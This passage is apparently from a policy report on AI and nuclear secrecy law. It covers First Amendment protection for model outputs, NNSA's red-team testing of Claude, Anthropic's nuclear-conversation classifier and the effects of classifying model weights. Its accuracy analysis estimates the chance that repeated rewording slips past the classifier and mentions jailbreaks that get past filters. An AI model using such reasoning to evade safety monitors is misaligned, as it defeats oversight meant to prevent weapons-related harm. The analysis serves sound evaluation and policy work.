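Judges have said little about whether a model's answer is speech. The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after talking to a chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", but she did not hold that it isn't (quoted in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?*, 2025, which criticises her). She also allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to Akin's *District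 Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeal court will review her order.

Scholars disagree about how far the First Amendment protects model outputs, partly because they focus on different people. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) focuses on the speaker. It argues that a model's output is not speech because the model has no intentions, and that users therefore have no right to receive it. The law professor Peter Salib agrees that outputs are not protected speech, but he would give them some lesser protection because regulating tools such as loudspeakers indirectly burdens human speech.

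The law professor Eugene Volokh bases his argument for protecting AI answers on the interests of listeners. As Mark and Scher report, he notes that the Supreme Court has applied the First Amendment to the words of foreign propagandists and dead people because living Americans benefit from hearing them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), for example, the Court struck down a rule under which the Post Office held foreign communist mail until the addressee asked for it. Mark and Scher find this the most compelling argument for protection, but reply that having a listener does not make a noise speech. They would protect an answer as the amplified speech of the user who asked for it.

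That solution does not fit a user who asks about enrichment to learn about it. Volokh's approach explains her case better. The First Amendment also protects someone reading an encyclopedia, and a reader's interest in how a reactor works is the same whether a person or a model wrote the explanation.

A company can also claim the answers as its own speech. Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a social media company's choices about which posts to show can be expressive. He thinks the same is true of an AI company's choices about training data and guardrails. This became less certain in August 2026, when Judge Edward Davila refused to treat personalised social media feeds as the platforms' own speech, according to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*. He compared the feeds to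 "a mirror" of the user's interests and contrasted them with the companies' written content rules.

If other judges follow him, a company's decision to have its model refuse nuclear questions may be more clearly the company's own speech than the answers the model gives. A company that filters its model by choice does not infringe anyone's First Amendment rights, because the amendment restricts only the government. Filtering under official pressure can violate those rights. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

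Even full First Amendment protection would not cover every dangerous answer. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the free-speech organisation FIRE, describes a case in which two people needed liver transplants after trusting a published guide to mushrooms. An appeal court refused to hold the publisher liable, because authors would otherwise be afraid to write about anything risky. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another court allowed a lawsuit over a manual for contract killers after its publisher conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers. A developer that gave out nuclear details without meaning to help anyone build a weapon is much closer to the mushroom publisher.

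An agent that orders equipment or operates machinery raises an easier question, because the government can usually regulate what someone does even if the act also sends a message. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. The government therefore would not have to meet the prior-restraint test to stop an agent from buying centrifuge parts. That reasoning would not cover the agent's written explanation, which the government would object to only because of the information in it.

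No appeal court has yet ruled on whether a model's answers are speech, but one may soon. FIRE cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes one in which a woman whose husband died in a mass shooting is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

### Why a court might still defer

A judge who applied Stewart's words strictly would refuse most orders to suppress a model. But judges have several ways to avoid applying them strictly, and they sometimes do so when officials warn of weapons.

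A court can find that national security outweighs the speech interest while the case continues. In 2015 Defense Distributed challenged a federal export rule that kept its gun files off the internet. According to Midpage's case summary, *Defense Distributed v. United States*, the trial judge treated the files as speech but held that the rule was aimed at security rather than content. Midpage reports that on appeal the majority gave weight to the government's interest in national security and denied an injunction without deciding whether the rule was constitutional.

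Stagg, P.C. (2017), a law firm that wanted to republish public technical information, described an even starker result in its petition to the Supreme Court. The trial judge assumed that the government's licensing rule was unconstitutional and found that it was causing the firm irreparable harm, but left the rule in force because of the interest the government asserted. The developer in Case A would be in much the same position, since it would also be combining already public facts.

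Judges can also defer to the government on the facts. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid people to teach peaceful dispute resolution to two designated terrorist groups, although it had not shown that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher take this as evidence that predictions of future harm can be enough to restrict the release of a model. The comparison is weaker than they suggest. The law in *Holder* covered only help coordinated with the groups and left people free to speak independently, and a company that answers anonymous questions or publishes weights for everyone is not coordinating with anyone.

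Judges have further reasons to defer to the government when the information is nuclear. Congress specifically authorised injunctions under the Act, which it had not done for the Pentagon Papers. Brennan, one of the justices most hostile to prior restraints, used a nuclear holocaust as his example of a harm that might justify one in peacetime. The evidence that would settle the argument is classified, and a judge with no training in physics may hear it from only one side. A mistaken ruling about a bomb also risks more harm than one about a gun file. That last reason persuaded Warren, and it would probably persuade some judges today, at least for a few weeks while they examined the evidence.

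### Vagueness and overbreadth

A developer could also challenge the Act itself as too vague. A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if officials can enforce it however they like. The developer would say that it cannot know whether an answer is Restricted Data, because DOE will not show it the classification guides and may classify a new combination of public facts.

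The government would reply that a law is not vague just because some cases are hard to decide. Defense Distributed argued that New Jersey's ban on files that "may be used" to print a gun was vague because a file's usefulness depends on the programmer. The Third Circuit answered that the law covered a narrow class of files with a definite function, and that juries routinely decide technical questions. Whether data concerns the production of enriched uranium is arguably just as definite a question. But New Jersey published all its criteria, and DOE has not.

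The Act's requirement of intent or reason to believe also helps the government, because it protects people who violate the Act by accident. Warren rejected the vagueness argument as it applied to Morland, whom officials had already warned. A developer's vagueness argument would be strongest if it were charged over a compilation that nobody had warned it about, and very weak if DOE had already sent it a letter identifying the answer.

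An overbreadth challenge argues that a law restricts so much protected speech, compared with what it may properly restrict, that a court should strike it down for everyone. The Act's words "all data" support such a challenge because they cover harmless facts as well as dangerous ones, but DOE has declassified most of the harmless facts. Courts have also become reluctant to strike down whole statutes on this ground. In *Matthew Green v. DOJ*, a federal appeals court rejected overbreadth and prior-restraint challenges to the ban on breaking digital locks, after the plaintiffs had dropped their claims about their own work. A developer would do better to argue only that the Act cannot apply to its own model.

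### Extending born-secret rules to AI research

Some researchers want to use the Act as a pattern for controlling research on AI itself. Mark and Scher discuss a system in which agencies could classify sensitive AI research, including private work. They call the Act "a ready precedent" but do not endorse the policy as a priority. They accept that no agency has the power to run such a system now, because courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance. A developer could use the same rule against DOE if DOE suddenly claimed that the Act covered general-purpose models used by millions of people.

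Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute argues that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. The draft treaty, which cites the Act among its precedents, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for limits on computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants and review before publication, and says that penalties could plausibly include prison.

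Nuclear history gives these proposals some support. Mark and Scher recount that physicists led by Leo Szilard began to withhold results in 1940, before any government required it. One withheld paper reported a measurement that guided American reactor design. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and chose a material they could never get enough of. Withholding the paper may have delayed the German programme by years.

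The objection is that nuclear secrecy covered a narrow field and was never the only safeguard. The government also controlled the uranium and plutonium, so a person who learned a secret could not do much with it. AI research needs computers, which are on sale everywhere. Scher cites an estimate that developers produced about half of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading open models of 2024 using less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. He considers that amount effectively undetectable. Mark and Scher conclude that this makes strict classification more necessary. But the same facts suggest that classification would fail more often and would have to intrude on many more people to succeed.

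A ban on AI research would also be harder to define. Section 11(y) names three subjects, and a physicist usually knows whether she is working on one of them. But the same improvement in AI training can serve both a translation app and a dangerous system, and Scher deliberately leaves open which research a ban would cover. A law that was equally unspecific would be much more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge than the Act is.

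Such a law would also have to pass the prior-restraint test. Mark and Scher admit that no clear precedent allows a restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones, and that the government would need hard evidence of danger. In 1979 the government could at least point to a weapon that existed. Signing the treaty would not remove the problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot give the government powers that the Constitution denies it.

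## How the government tests models for nuclear knowledge without handing over secrets

Before the government can ask a court to stop a model from giving out Restricted Data, someone has to find out whether it does. DOE officials know what to look for, but private companies hold the leading models and cannot lawfully learn what the officials know. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains the nuclear stockpile and works against proliferation, began working on this problem with Anthropic in April 2024. NNSA tested Anthropic's model in a secure facility, then gave the company a description of worrying conversations rather than the secrets themselves.

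### The no-comment rule

The ordinary access rules stop DOE from giving a developer a list of secrets to filter out. DOE could clear a few of the developer's employees, but they could not share what they learned with the uncleared colleagues who train the model.

Section 1045.65 of the Code of Federal Regulations, known as the "no comment" policy, also prevents officials from discussing what is already public. It forbids them to confirm that a suspected secret is accurate, but does not plainly forbid them to deny it. If officials denied only the false claims, their silence about the others would reveal that those were true, so the policy works only if they don't comment on true or false claims.

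It is unclear whether the rule covers a model's answers. Part 1045 does not define "open literature", and an answer on one tester's screen is not literature in any ordinary sense. This gap doesn't help a developer much, because if the answer is Restricted Data, an official who confirms it to an uncleared engineer has probably disclosed Restricted Data anyway.

The rules also affect how officials write test questions. A question that borrows suspect material from a public website needs the same review as a report that borrows it. Agencies may share unclassified documents that contain topics from DOE's classification guides only with people who have a need to know, so testers cannot simply send a company the guides' headings.

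### How test feedback can disclose a secret

Suppose the secret is the proportion of rye in a bakery's loaf, which could be any of 1,000 values. A company's model outputs the claim that the loaf is more than half rye, and an official replies only that this is right or wrong. Each such reply can rule out half of the remaining values, so ten replies are enough to find the exact proportion (2^10 = 1,024), even though the official never stated it.

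Reporting only a total score is safer. If officials say that a model answered 62 of 100 questions correctly, the company does not know which 62. But if the company knows the questions, it can change one answer and submit the model again, and a score of 63 would show that the new answer is right. Officials can prevent this by keeping the questions secret and reporting scores rarely, but then the company learns that its model has a problem and not what to fix.

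An official who asks a company to block one answer, or to delete one web page from its training text, can also disclose a secret, because the company learns that the answer or page is worth suppressing. The government made the same mistake on a larger scale when it confirmed that Morland was largely right by suing The Progressive.

### Testing Claude in a top secret environment

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in November 2024 that NNSA had been red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April, trying to get information from it that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. It had prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

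If a weapons expert typed a question that revealed a secret into Anthropic's public website, the question would go to the company's servers. In a secure facility, the expert can ask it without the company seeing the question or the answer. Because Claude only answered questions, the tests alone would not have put any secrets into its weights.

However, a top secret environment is not necessarily approved for Restricted Data, because Top Secret is a classification level and Restricted Data is a category of classified information. In June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud for Secret Restricted Data, also with Amazon (NNSA 2026). A spokesperson told FedScoop (*NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*) that it was the first cloud environment with enterprise authorisation for this type of classified data. The 2024 tests may therefore have relied on what the testers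 knew rather than on classified files, although a narrower approval could have covered some files.

Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found. It told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, described only the purpose of the tests, saying the agency had a reason to evaluate whether AI can generate outputs that "could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks".

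### The risk indicators and the classifier

After about a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard, which Anthropic describes in *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. NNSA gave the company a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let the agency share it with the company's team.

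Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an automated system that sorts conversations into concerning and benign ones. Testing it required examples, but Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and NNSA had to protect classified information. So Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated more in the same style, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

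The indicators avoid most of the difficulties with feedback because they concern conversations, not facts. When NNSA agrees that a prompt is concerning, the company learns that someone who asks it may intend harm, but not what the correct answer is. The labels still reveal a little, because they show which subjects worry officials. A company could learn more by submitting many prompts that differ only slightly, but it has no obvious motive to do so, and NNSA could refuse to label them.

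When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, the company was already using it on part of Claude's traffic. Anthropic describes the classifier as a tool for monitoring conversations, but Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) says it can block them. The article also gives conversations about building nuclear reactors as an example of what the classifier blocks. This is almost certainly wrong, because Anthropic lists nuclear energy among the benign subjects and civilian reactor technology is mostly unclassified.

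### The published test results

Anthropic reported that, in a test with synthetic prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier determines "with 96% accuracy" when a conversation is likely to cause harm. That figure includes benign prompts the classifier labelled correctly, so it is not the percentage of harmful conversations it catches.

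The accuracy figure also depends on the mixture of prompts in the test, which Anthropic did not publish but which follows from the other figures. All the errors were missed concerning prompts. If *h* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

*h* × 5.2% = 3.8%, so *h* ≈ 73%.

If the test had about 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and about 80 were benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones. A classifier that called every prompt concerning would have been 73% accurate on the same test.

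The test was probably easier than real use. The prompts were based on NNSA's examples, and NNSA also wrote the indicators behind the classifier, so both reflect the same experts' idea of a suspicious question. A foreign engineer who hides the purpose of a question may not fit that idea. Anthropic also improved the classifier in response to NNSA's comments, and does not say in its account whether the final figures come from prompts it had set aside for testing. If they don't, the result partly measures how well the company corrected known mistakes.

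### What 96% accuracy means when most questions are harmless

Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear subjects is a student, a journalist or someone following the news. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 out of one million conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects are concerning. A classifier that flagged nothing would then be 99.99% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether a classifier works.

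A more useful measure is the share of flagged conversations that are really concerning. Let *b* be the proportion of conversations that are concerning, *d* the share of them that the classifier detects, and *f* the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is

*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

With *d* at 94.8%, the classifier catches about 95 of the 100 concerning conversations. Everything else depends on *f*.

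| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 95 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 1% |
| 3.75% | 37,496 | 95 | 0.25% |

Anthropic's result of zero false positives belongs in the first row of the table, but about 80 benign prompts are too few to establish that rate. When a test finds no errors in *n* attempts, the upper limit on the true error rate is roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Here that is 3/80, or 3.75%, so the result is compatible with every row. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts, similar to what users really ask, with no false positives.

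A classifier can be useful even if few of its flags are correct. Reducing a million conversations to ten thousand helps considerably if another tool or a person can quickly dismiss the harmless ones. But a company would be wrong to suspend every flagged account, and DOE would be wrong to treat a flag as evidence that a user was seeking Restricted Data.

### What happened when Anthropic deployed it

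Anthropic concluded from the synthetic test that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. In real use, however, when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic corrected this by adding a second step, in which an automated system summarises several flagged conversations together. With the extra context, the system recognised them as discussions of current affairs.

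Anthropic also reports that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some of its own red-teamers entered during routine testing, without knowing the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because nobody wrote the prompts to suit the classifier. But professional red-teamers tend to ask for dangerous things openly, and Anthropic does not say how many of their prompts the classifier missed. Misses among ordinary users are also hard to count because nobody reviews the conversations that the classifier does not flag.

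The effect of the classifier's errors depends on whether it blocks requests or only monitors them. Suppose a user rewords the same request 20 times, and each version independently has a 5.2% chance of escaping detection. If the classifier blocks, the user has about a 66% chance of getting at least one version through. If it only monitors, it is almost certain to flag the user at least once. Real attempts would not be independent, because a wording that works once tends to work again. With monitoring, the user may also have read the answer before anyone reviews the flag. If the answer contained Restricted Data, it has already been disclosed, and the company may now know enough that the next disclosure would be harder to excuse.

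No one can use the classifier to determine whether an answer is Restricted Data, because NNSA designed the indicators not to reveal this. A student's innocent conversation could include a leaked secret that a model has memorised. The classifier would also be right to flag a would-be bomb maker's conversation that contained only mistakes and disclosed nothing.

### What the 2024 memorandum told DOE to build

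In October 2024, while NNSA was testing Claude, the White House (2024) issued National Security Memorandum 25 on AI. The memorandum would have made such tests routine. It asked the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to test companies' models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and gave nuclear and radiological testing to DOE, acting mainly through NNSA.

DOE had 120 days to seek to develop the capability for "rapid systematic testing" of models. The memorandum called for facilities that could run classified and unclassified tests, "including using restricted data". DOE was also to create automated tests and an interface for human testers, and to work out the legal and technical steps for moving companies' models into the facilities quickly and securely. Within 180 days, it was to be able to complete an initial evaluation of a leading model no more than 30 days after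 receiving it.

The evaluations were to cover models as their developers supplied them and, where appropriate, models that testers had trained further to improve their performance. Further training matters because a model that fails a test may be able to answer but refuse, or may need a differently worded question. But if testers train a copy on Restricted Data and the copy then answers correctly, they have learned little about the original, and the copy has become a classified object that they cannot return to the company.

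DOE also had to send the President an annual report summarising its tests and recommending any corrective action. The memorandum said this could include action to "safeguard and prevent unauthorized disclosure of restricted data" under the Atomic Energy Act. It did not specify whether a private developer would have to take that action or whether it concerned DOE's own facilities, but the clause shows that officials had at least considered that a test might raise a question under the Act. The memorandum gave DOE no power to make a company hand over a model, because the 30 days began only once NNSA had received it.

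A separate provision required DOE, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to consider how AI affects their declassification decisions, because AI systems had already extracted information from redacted documents. Compilation is therefore also a problem for redaction, since an official who removes a secret from a document must now consider whether a model could work it out from what remains.

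### What survives of the memorandum

The 120-day deadline fell in February 2025, a month after President Trump took office. On June 5, 2026, he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The published text does not tell DOE to test models for nuclear knowledge, and it has no equivalent of the 30-day evaluation or the annual report. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the old memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. Neither complaint seems to concern testing models for nuclear knowledge, and that requirement may have been dropped only because it was in the same document.

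Some of the new provisions could support similar work. DOE and other agencies had 120 days, until early October 2026, to develop partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-team exercises. However, the partnerships' stated purpose is to protect American AI from threats such as rivals copying its abilities, so the exercises may test a company's defences rather than its model's knowledge of weapons. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex that could contain a duty to test models for nuclear knowledge.

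NSPM-11 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. NNSA can still test any model that a company offers it, and DOE's authority under the Atomic Energy Act comes from Congress. But in June 2026 the government lost its public commitment to carry out the tests, along with the deadlines and the requirement to tell the President the results.

The administration moved the other way on cyber risks. Three days before signing NSPM-11, Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up classified benchmarking of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) treats the two directives together as a turn towards caution, but that description fits the cyber provisions much better than the nuclear ones.

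Congress could restore a duty by statute. According to King & Spalding's *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a DOE programme to evaluate advanced AI systems. Hawley described the programme's reporting and monitoring as mandatory, unlike the voluntary framework for cyber tests.

### Anthropic's dispute with the government

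Voluntary testing also depends on the company and the government being on good terms. In early 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms without assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered most agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

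Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* reported that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its use of the company's technology. It is not publicly clear whether NNSA stopped testing Claude. An order to stop using a product does not obviously forbid officials from checking whether it is dangerous, but in practice they need the company's cooperation, a secure copy of the model and a contract or agreement that covers both. The classifier runs on Anthropic's systems, so the company could keep using it without NNSA's help, but it would lose the experts who could tell it when the indicators needed updating.

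### Other developers and their published findings

Anthropic offered its method to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a programme that draws on experts from member companies and consults outside specialists in nuclear security and disarmament. The Forum warns that publications on AI and nuclear threats may spread dangerous information or draw attention to it, so it releases material only after expert review. The Forum does not say which members have adopted NNSA's indicators.

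OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks before release. Two months later the government gave nuclear testing to DOE, so that agreement is of little use for understanding how such testing works. Only Anthropic has published a step-by-step account of NNSA's role in testing a commercial model.

System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, give little indication of what companies now test. In February 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In July, the corresponding heading in its card for Claude Opus 5 named only chemical and biological risks. The change does not show whether the company gave nuclear risks less attention, discussed them elsewhere, or could not publish the results of important tests done by NNSA.

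The public evidence about models' nuclear knowledge is much weaker than the evidence about how well they memorise novels. If a model reproduces a page of Harry Potter, researchers can publish the page for others to check, but they can't do the same with a classified report. An experiment limited to unclassified questions would show only that a model knows published nuclear physics, as one would expect.

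### Khlaaf's criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, has a background in nuclear safety. The institute's *Anthropic has a plan* reports that she considers the promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier protects nothing if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

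The public has no evidence that Claude knew a secret. A company that announces a safeguard benefits from making its product seem powerful enough to need one, and NNSA benefits from being seen to deal with AI. Since neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published the test results, outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier guards against an ability Claude has or one it might acquire.

Her conclusion is too strong, because a model could get a secret from leaked text or by combining public facts, as the Livermore physicists did. An AI agent can also search the internet for documents that were not in its training text. This does not show that Claude could do any of these things in 2025, but training on public data does not rule it out.

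The classifier could also be useful even if Claude knew nothing secret. It flags people who appear to want a weapon, and they are worth noticing whether or not Claude can help them. Ordinary technical help may matter too, since a weapons programme needs a lot of unclassified engineering.

In its published explanation, Anthropic mostly points to future models, saying that "as AI models become more capable" it needs to watch whether they can provide dangerous technical knowledge. That is a reasonable case for building the tool early, whether or not Claude knew any secrets. But it doesn't answer Khlaaf's strongest point. If NNSA's testers failed to get a secret out of the model, the questions may have been good and the model safe, the questions may have been poor, or the model may have had nothing to reveal. In the last case, the test shows little about how the same questions would work on a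 more capable model.

### Whether anyone has said that a model held Restricted Data

No developer or government agency appears to have said publicly that a model contained or produced Restricted Data. In its account, Anthropic refers to "dangerous technical knowledge" and "concerning" conversations, which are not legal categories. Its uncleared staff could not have said with any confidence that a model's answers included Restricted Data, because they would not know which answers were classified.

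The lack of a public statement is almost no evidence of whether Claude can reproduce a secret, because a cleared official who had seen it tested would have to keep quiet whatever the result. NNSA could perhaps announce that a particular model had passed its tests, but if it then made no such announcement about a later model, that model would appear to have failed.

The government would have to publish a notice only if the Secretary of Energy made a written determination, and that notice, in the Federal Register, would not have to mention a model or a company. If officials decided that the model had only repeated an existing secret, there would be no notice.

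## What classifying a model would change

Suppose a commercial model reveals a sensitive detail of an enrichment process to anyone who asks, and the Secretary of Energy signs a determination that the detail is Restricted Data. Only the detail is Restricted Data, but the weights become classified matter if they contain or reveal it. The company could avoid most of the resulting duties by destroying the weights and training a replacement without the detail. If it keeps the model, its duties come from provisions that Congress and DOE wrote for laboratories, contractors and reactor companies. Several of these provisions bind only DOE or companies that have signed an agreement with it.

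### Keeping and running the weights

The Act does not let DOE simply take the file. Under section 146 (42 U.S.C. § 2166), DOE has "no power to control or restrict the dissemination of information" beyond what this or another law grants. The Act punishes communicating Restricted Data, not possessing it, so the company could keep its copy without committing an offence under it. If the company refused to hand over the weights, a prosecutor might try the Espionage Act, but it is doubtful whether that law covers a fact the government never had.

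The company could not safely keep running the model for the public. Once officials have told it what the model discloses, the next answer containing that information could meet the "reason to believe" test, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction. Both consequences follow fairly directly from the Act's text.

The rules on staff are less direct. Section 145 forbids DOE to allow anyone access to Restricted Data before an investigation of the person's character, associations and loyalty, unless DOE finds that earlier access is clearly consistent with the national interest. That duty falls on DOE, not on a company that already has the data. A later provision, in the U.S. Code's *Safeguards and Security Matters*, requires the same investigation for staff who work around Restricted Data at the weapons laboratories and production plants, and it doesn't mention private companies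 either. DOE can fine companies for poor security only if they have a DOE contract or agreement.

We can fairly safely infer that the company would end up signing an agreement, as KMS and the centrifuge companies did. DOE's rule for companies that need such data in their business is *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*, usually called Part 725, in the Code of Federal Regulations. A permit covers data on civil uses of atomic energy, so it could cover an enrichment detail but not a weapon design. A company whose model disclosed a weapon design would probably need a government contract or have to give up the weights.

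Foreign employees would be the worst affected. The Act does not require citizenship for access, but the executive branch's security rules almost always do, and the exception that lets contractors use some foreign specialists on classified work does not cover Restricted Data. Foreign researchers who helped build the model would lose access to it. DOE would also examine the company's foreign investors.

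The weights would also have to move, because a commercial model normally runs on rented computers in several data centres, whose staff have no clearances. The closest thing to an approved site is the cloud for Secret Restricted Data that NNSA launched with Amazon in June 2026, but NNSA set it up for its own work. Nothing public suggests that it has the capacity to serve a commercial model, or that DOE would let a company use it for that.

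Moving the weights closer to the laboratories creates a security risk of its own. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that classified weapons systems sit on networks with no outside connection, but much of the research around them is not isolated in this way. If companies develop leading AI models alongside that research, a spy who breaks in to steal a model might also get information close to nuclear work.

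### What customers would lose

Customers of the public service would almost certainly lose access to the model, although no provision of the Act requires this. If the company kept offering it, it would be running classified matter on an unapproved network. It could argue that customers received nothing classified if it were sure that a filter blocked the classified detail every time, but each jailbreak that got past it would be a disclosure by a company that DOE had already warned.

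Many customers use models indirectly. Greenberg Traurig, advising companies after the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, noted that firms build models into internal tools, autonomous agents and sales systems, some of which switch to the newest model automatically. A firm might not know that it depended on a withdrawn model until something stopped working. Unlike those export controls, classification might also mean that customers who had saved old answers had Restricted Data in their files, and neither they nor the AI company could tell which answers to delete without knowing what the secret was.

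### Challenge and compensation

The company would first struggle to find out what it was challenging, because DOE could not normally explain the determination to the company's staff until it had cleared them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a cleared employee or lawyer could then file a formal challenge. The Director of the Office of Classification would decide it, with an appeal to the Director of Environment, Health, Safety and Security. These procedures make sense when a laboratory disputes a classifier's decision, but here both officials would be reviewing a decision that their own Secretary had signed.

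A company would have a better chance in court. Section 181 of the Act applies the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies to decisions under the Act, and requires the agency to protect Restricted Data with as little damage as possible to the parties' rights. A company could therefore ask a judge to rule that the Secretary had ignored DOE's own criteria, or that "all data" does not include private work. It is unclear how closely a judge would review the technical judgement. The Progressive's experience suggests that the company would win more easily on legal arguments than on arguments about the physics.

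The Act offers little compensation. Section 171 requires the government to pay just compensation when it requisitions property under certain sections, but those sections concern things such as nuclear materials and production plants. Section 173 provides compensation for Restricted Data only when it comes from a private patent application and the government passes it to another country. Section 157 lets DOE make an award to someone who reports a useful nuclear invention and has no other right to payment. That might help the company in Case D, whose agent found something new, but DOE can refuse.

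Otherwise the company would have to argue that the government had taken its property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires payment. Model weights are valuable and their owners keep them secret, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property. The government would answer that the company still has the weights. It could also cite *United States v. Caltex* (1952), in which the Court refused to compensate oil companies after the Army blew up their depots in Manila to keep them from the Japanese. That case concerned wartime property about to fall into enemy hands, but courts may treat other losses caused by national defence similarly. A company with a model worth billions would probably sue, and the result would be hard to predict.

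### A model that people have already copied

All of this assumes the company controls the only copies of the weights. If it had published them a year earlier, the same determination would have very different effects.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's copy | The company can lock it up or delete it | The same, but this changes little |
| Other copies in the United States | A few, mostly with cloud hosts | Unknown holders, whom officials must find before a court can order them to do anything |
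| Copies abroad | Those in the company's own foreign data centres, or stolen ones | Out of reach of American courts in practice |
| Altered versions | The company knows which ones it made | Strangers have modified, compressed and renamed them |
| What a public announcement tells a foreign government | That a model it cannot obtain holds a secret | Which file to examine |

Publication would not declassify the model, so thousands of Americans would have classified matter on their computers. They could keep it, but anyone who passed it on after an official announcement would be taking a risk. Similarly, after WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables in 2010, the White House reminded federal employees that the cables were still classified and that they should not read them on ordinary computers, even though the public could read them in newspapers.

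DOE would have to decide whether to name the model publicly. Naming it would warn the people who hold copies, but would also tell every foreign weapons programme where to look. If DOE didn't name it, holders would have no reason to stop sharing the file. The Federal Register notice need not give any details, so DOE could sign a determination that almost nobody would know enough to obey. Officials might sensibly decide to do nothing, or to declassify the information in the model if it was now widely known.

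Testing an open model before release is therefore much more useful than classifying it afterwards. The voluntary testing framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 does not cover open models, but sources told The Daily Signal that it could later (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026).

### What outsiders could no longer check

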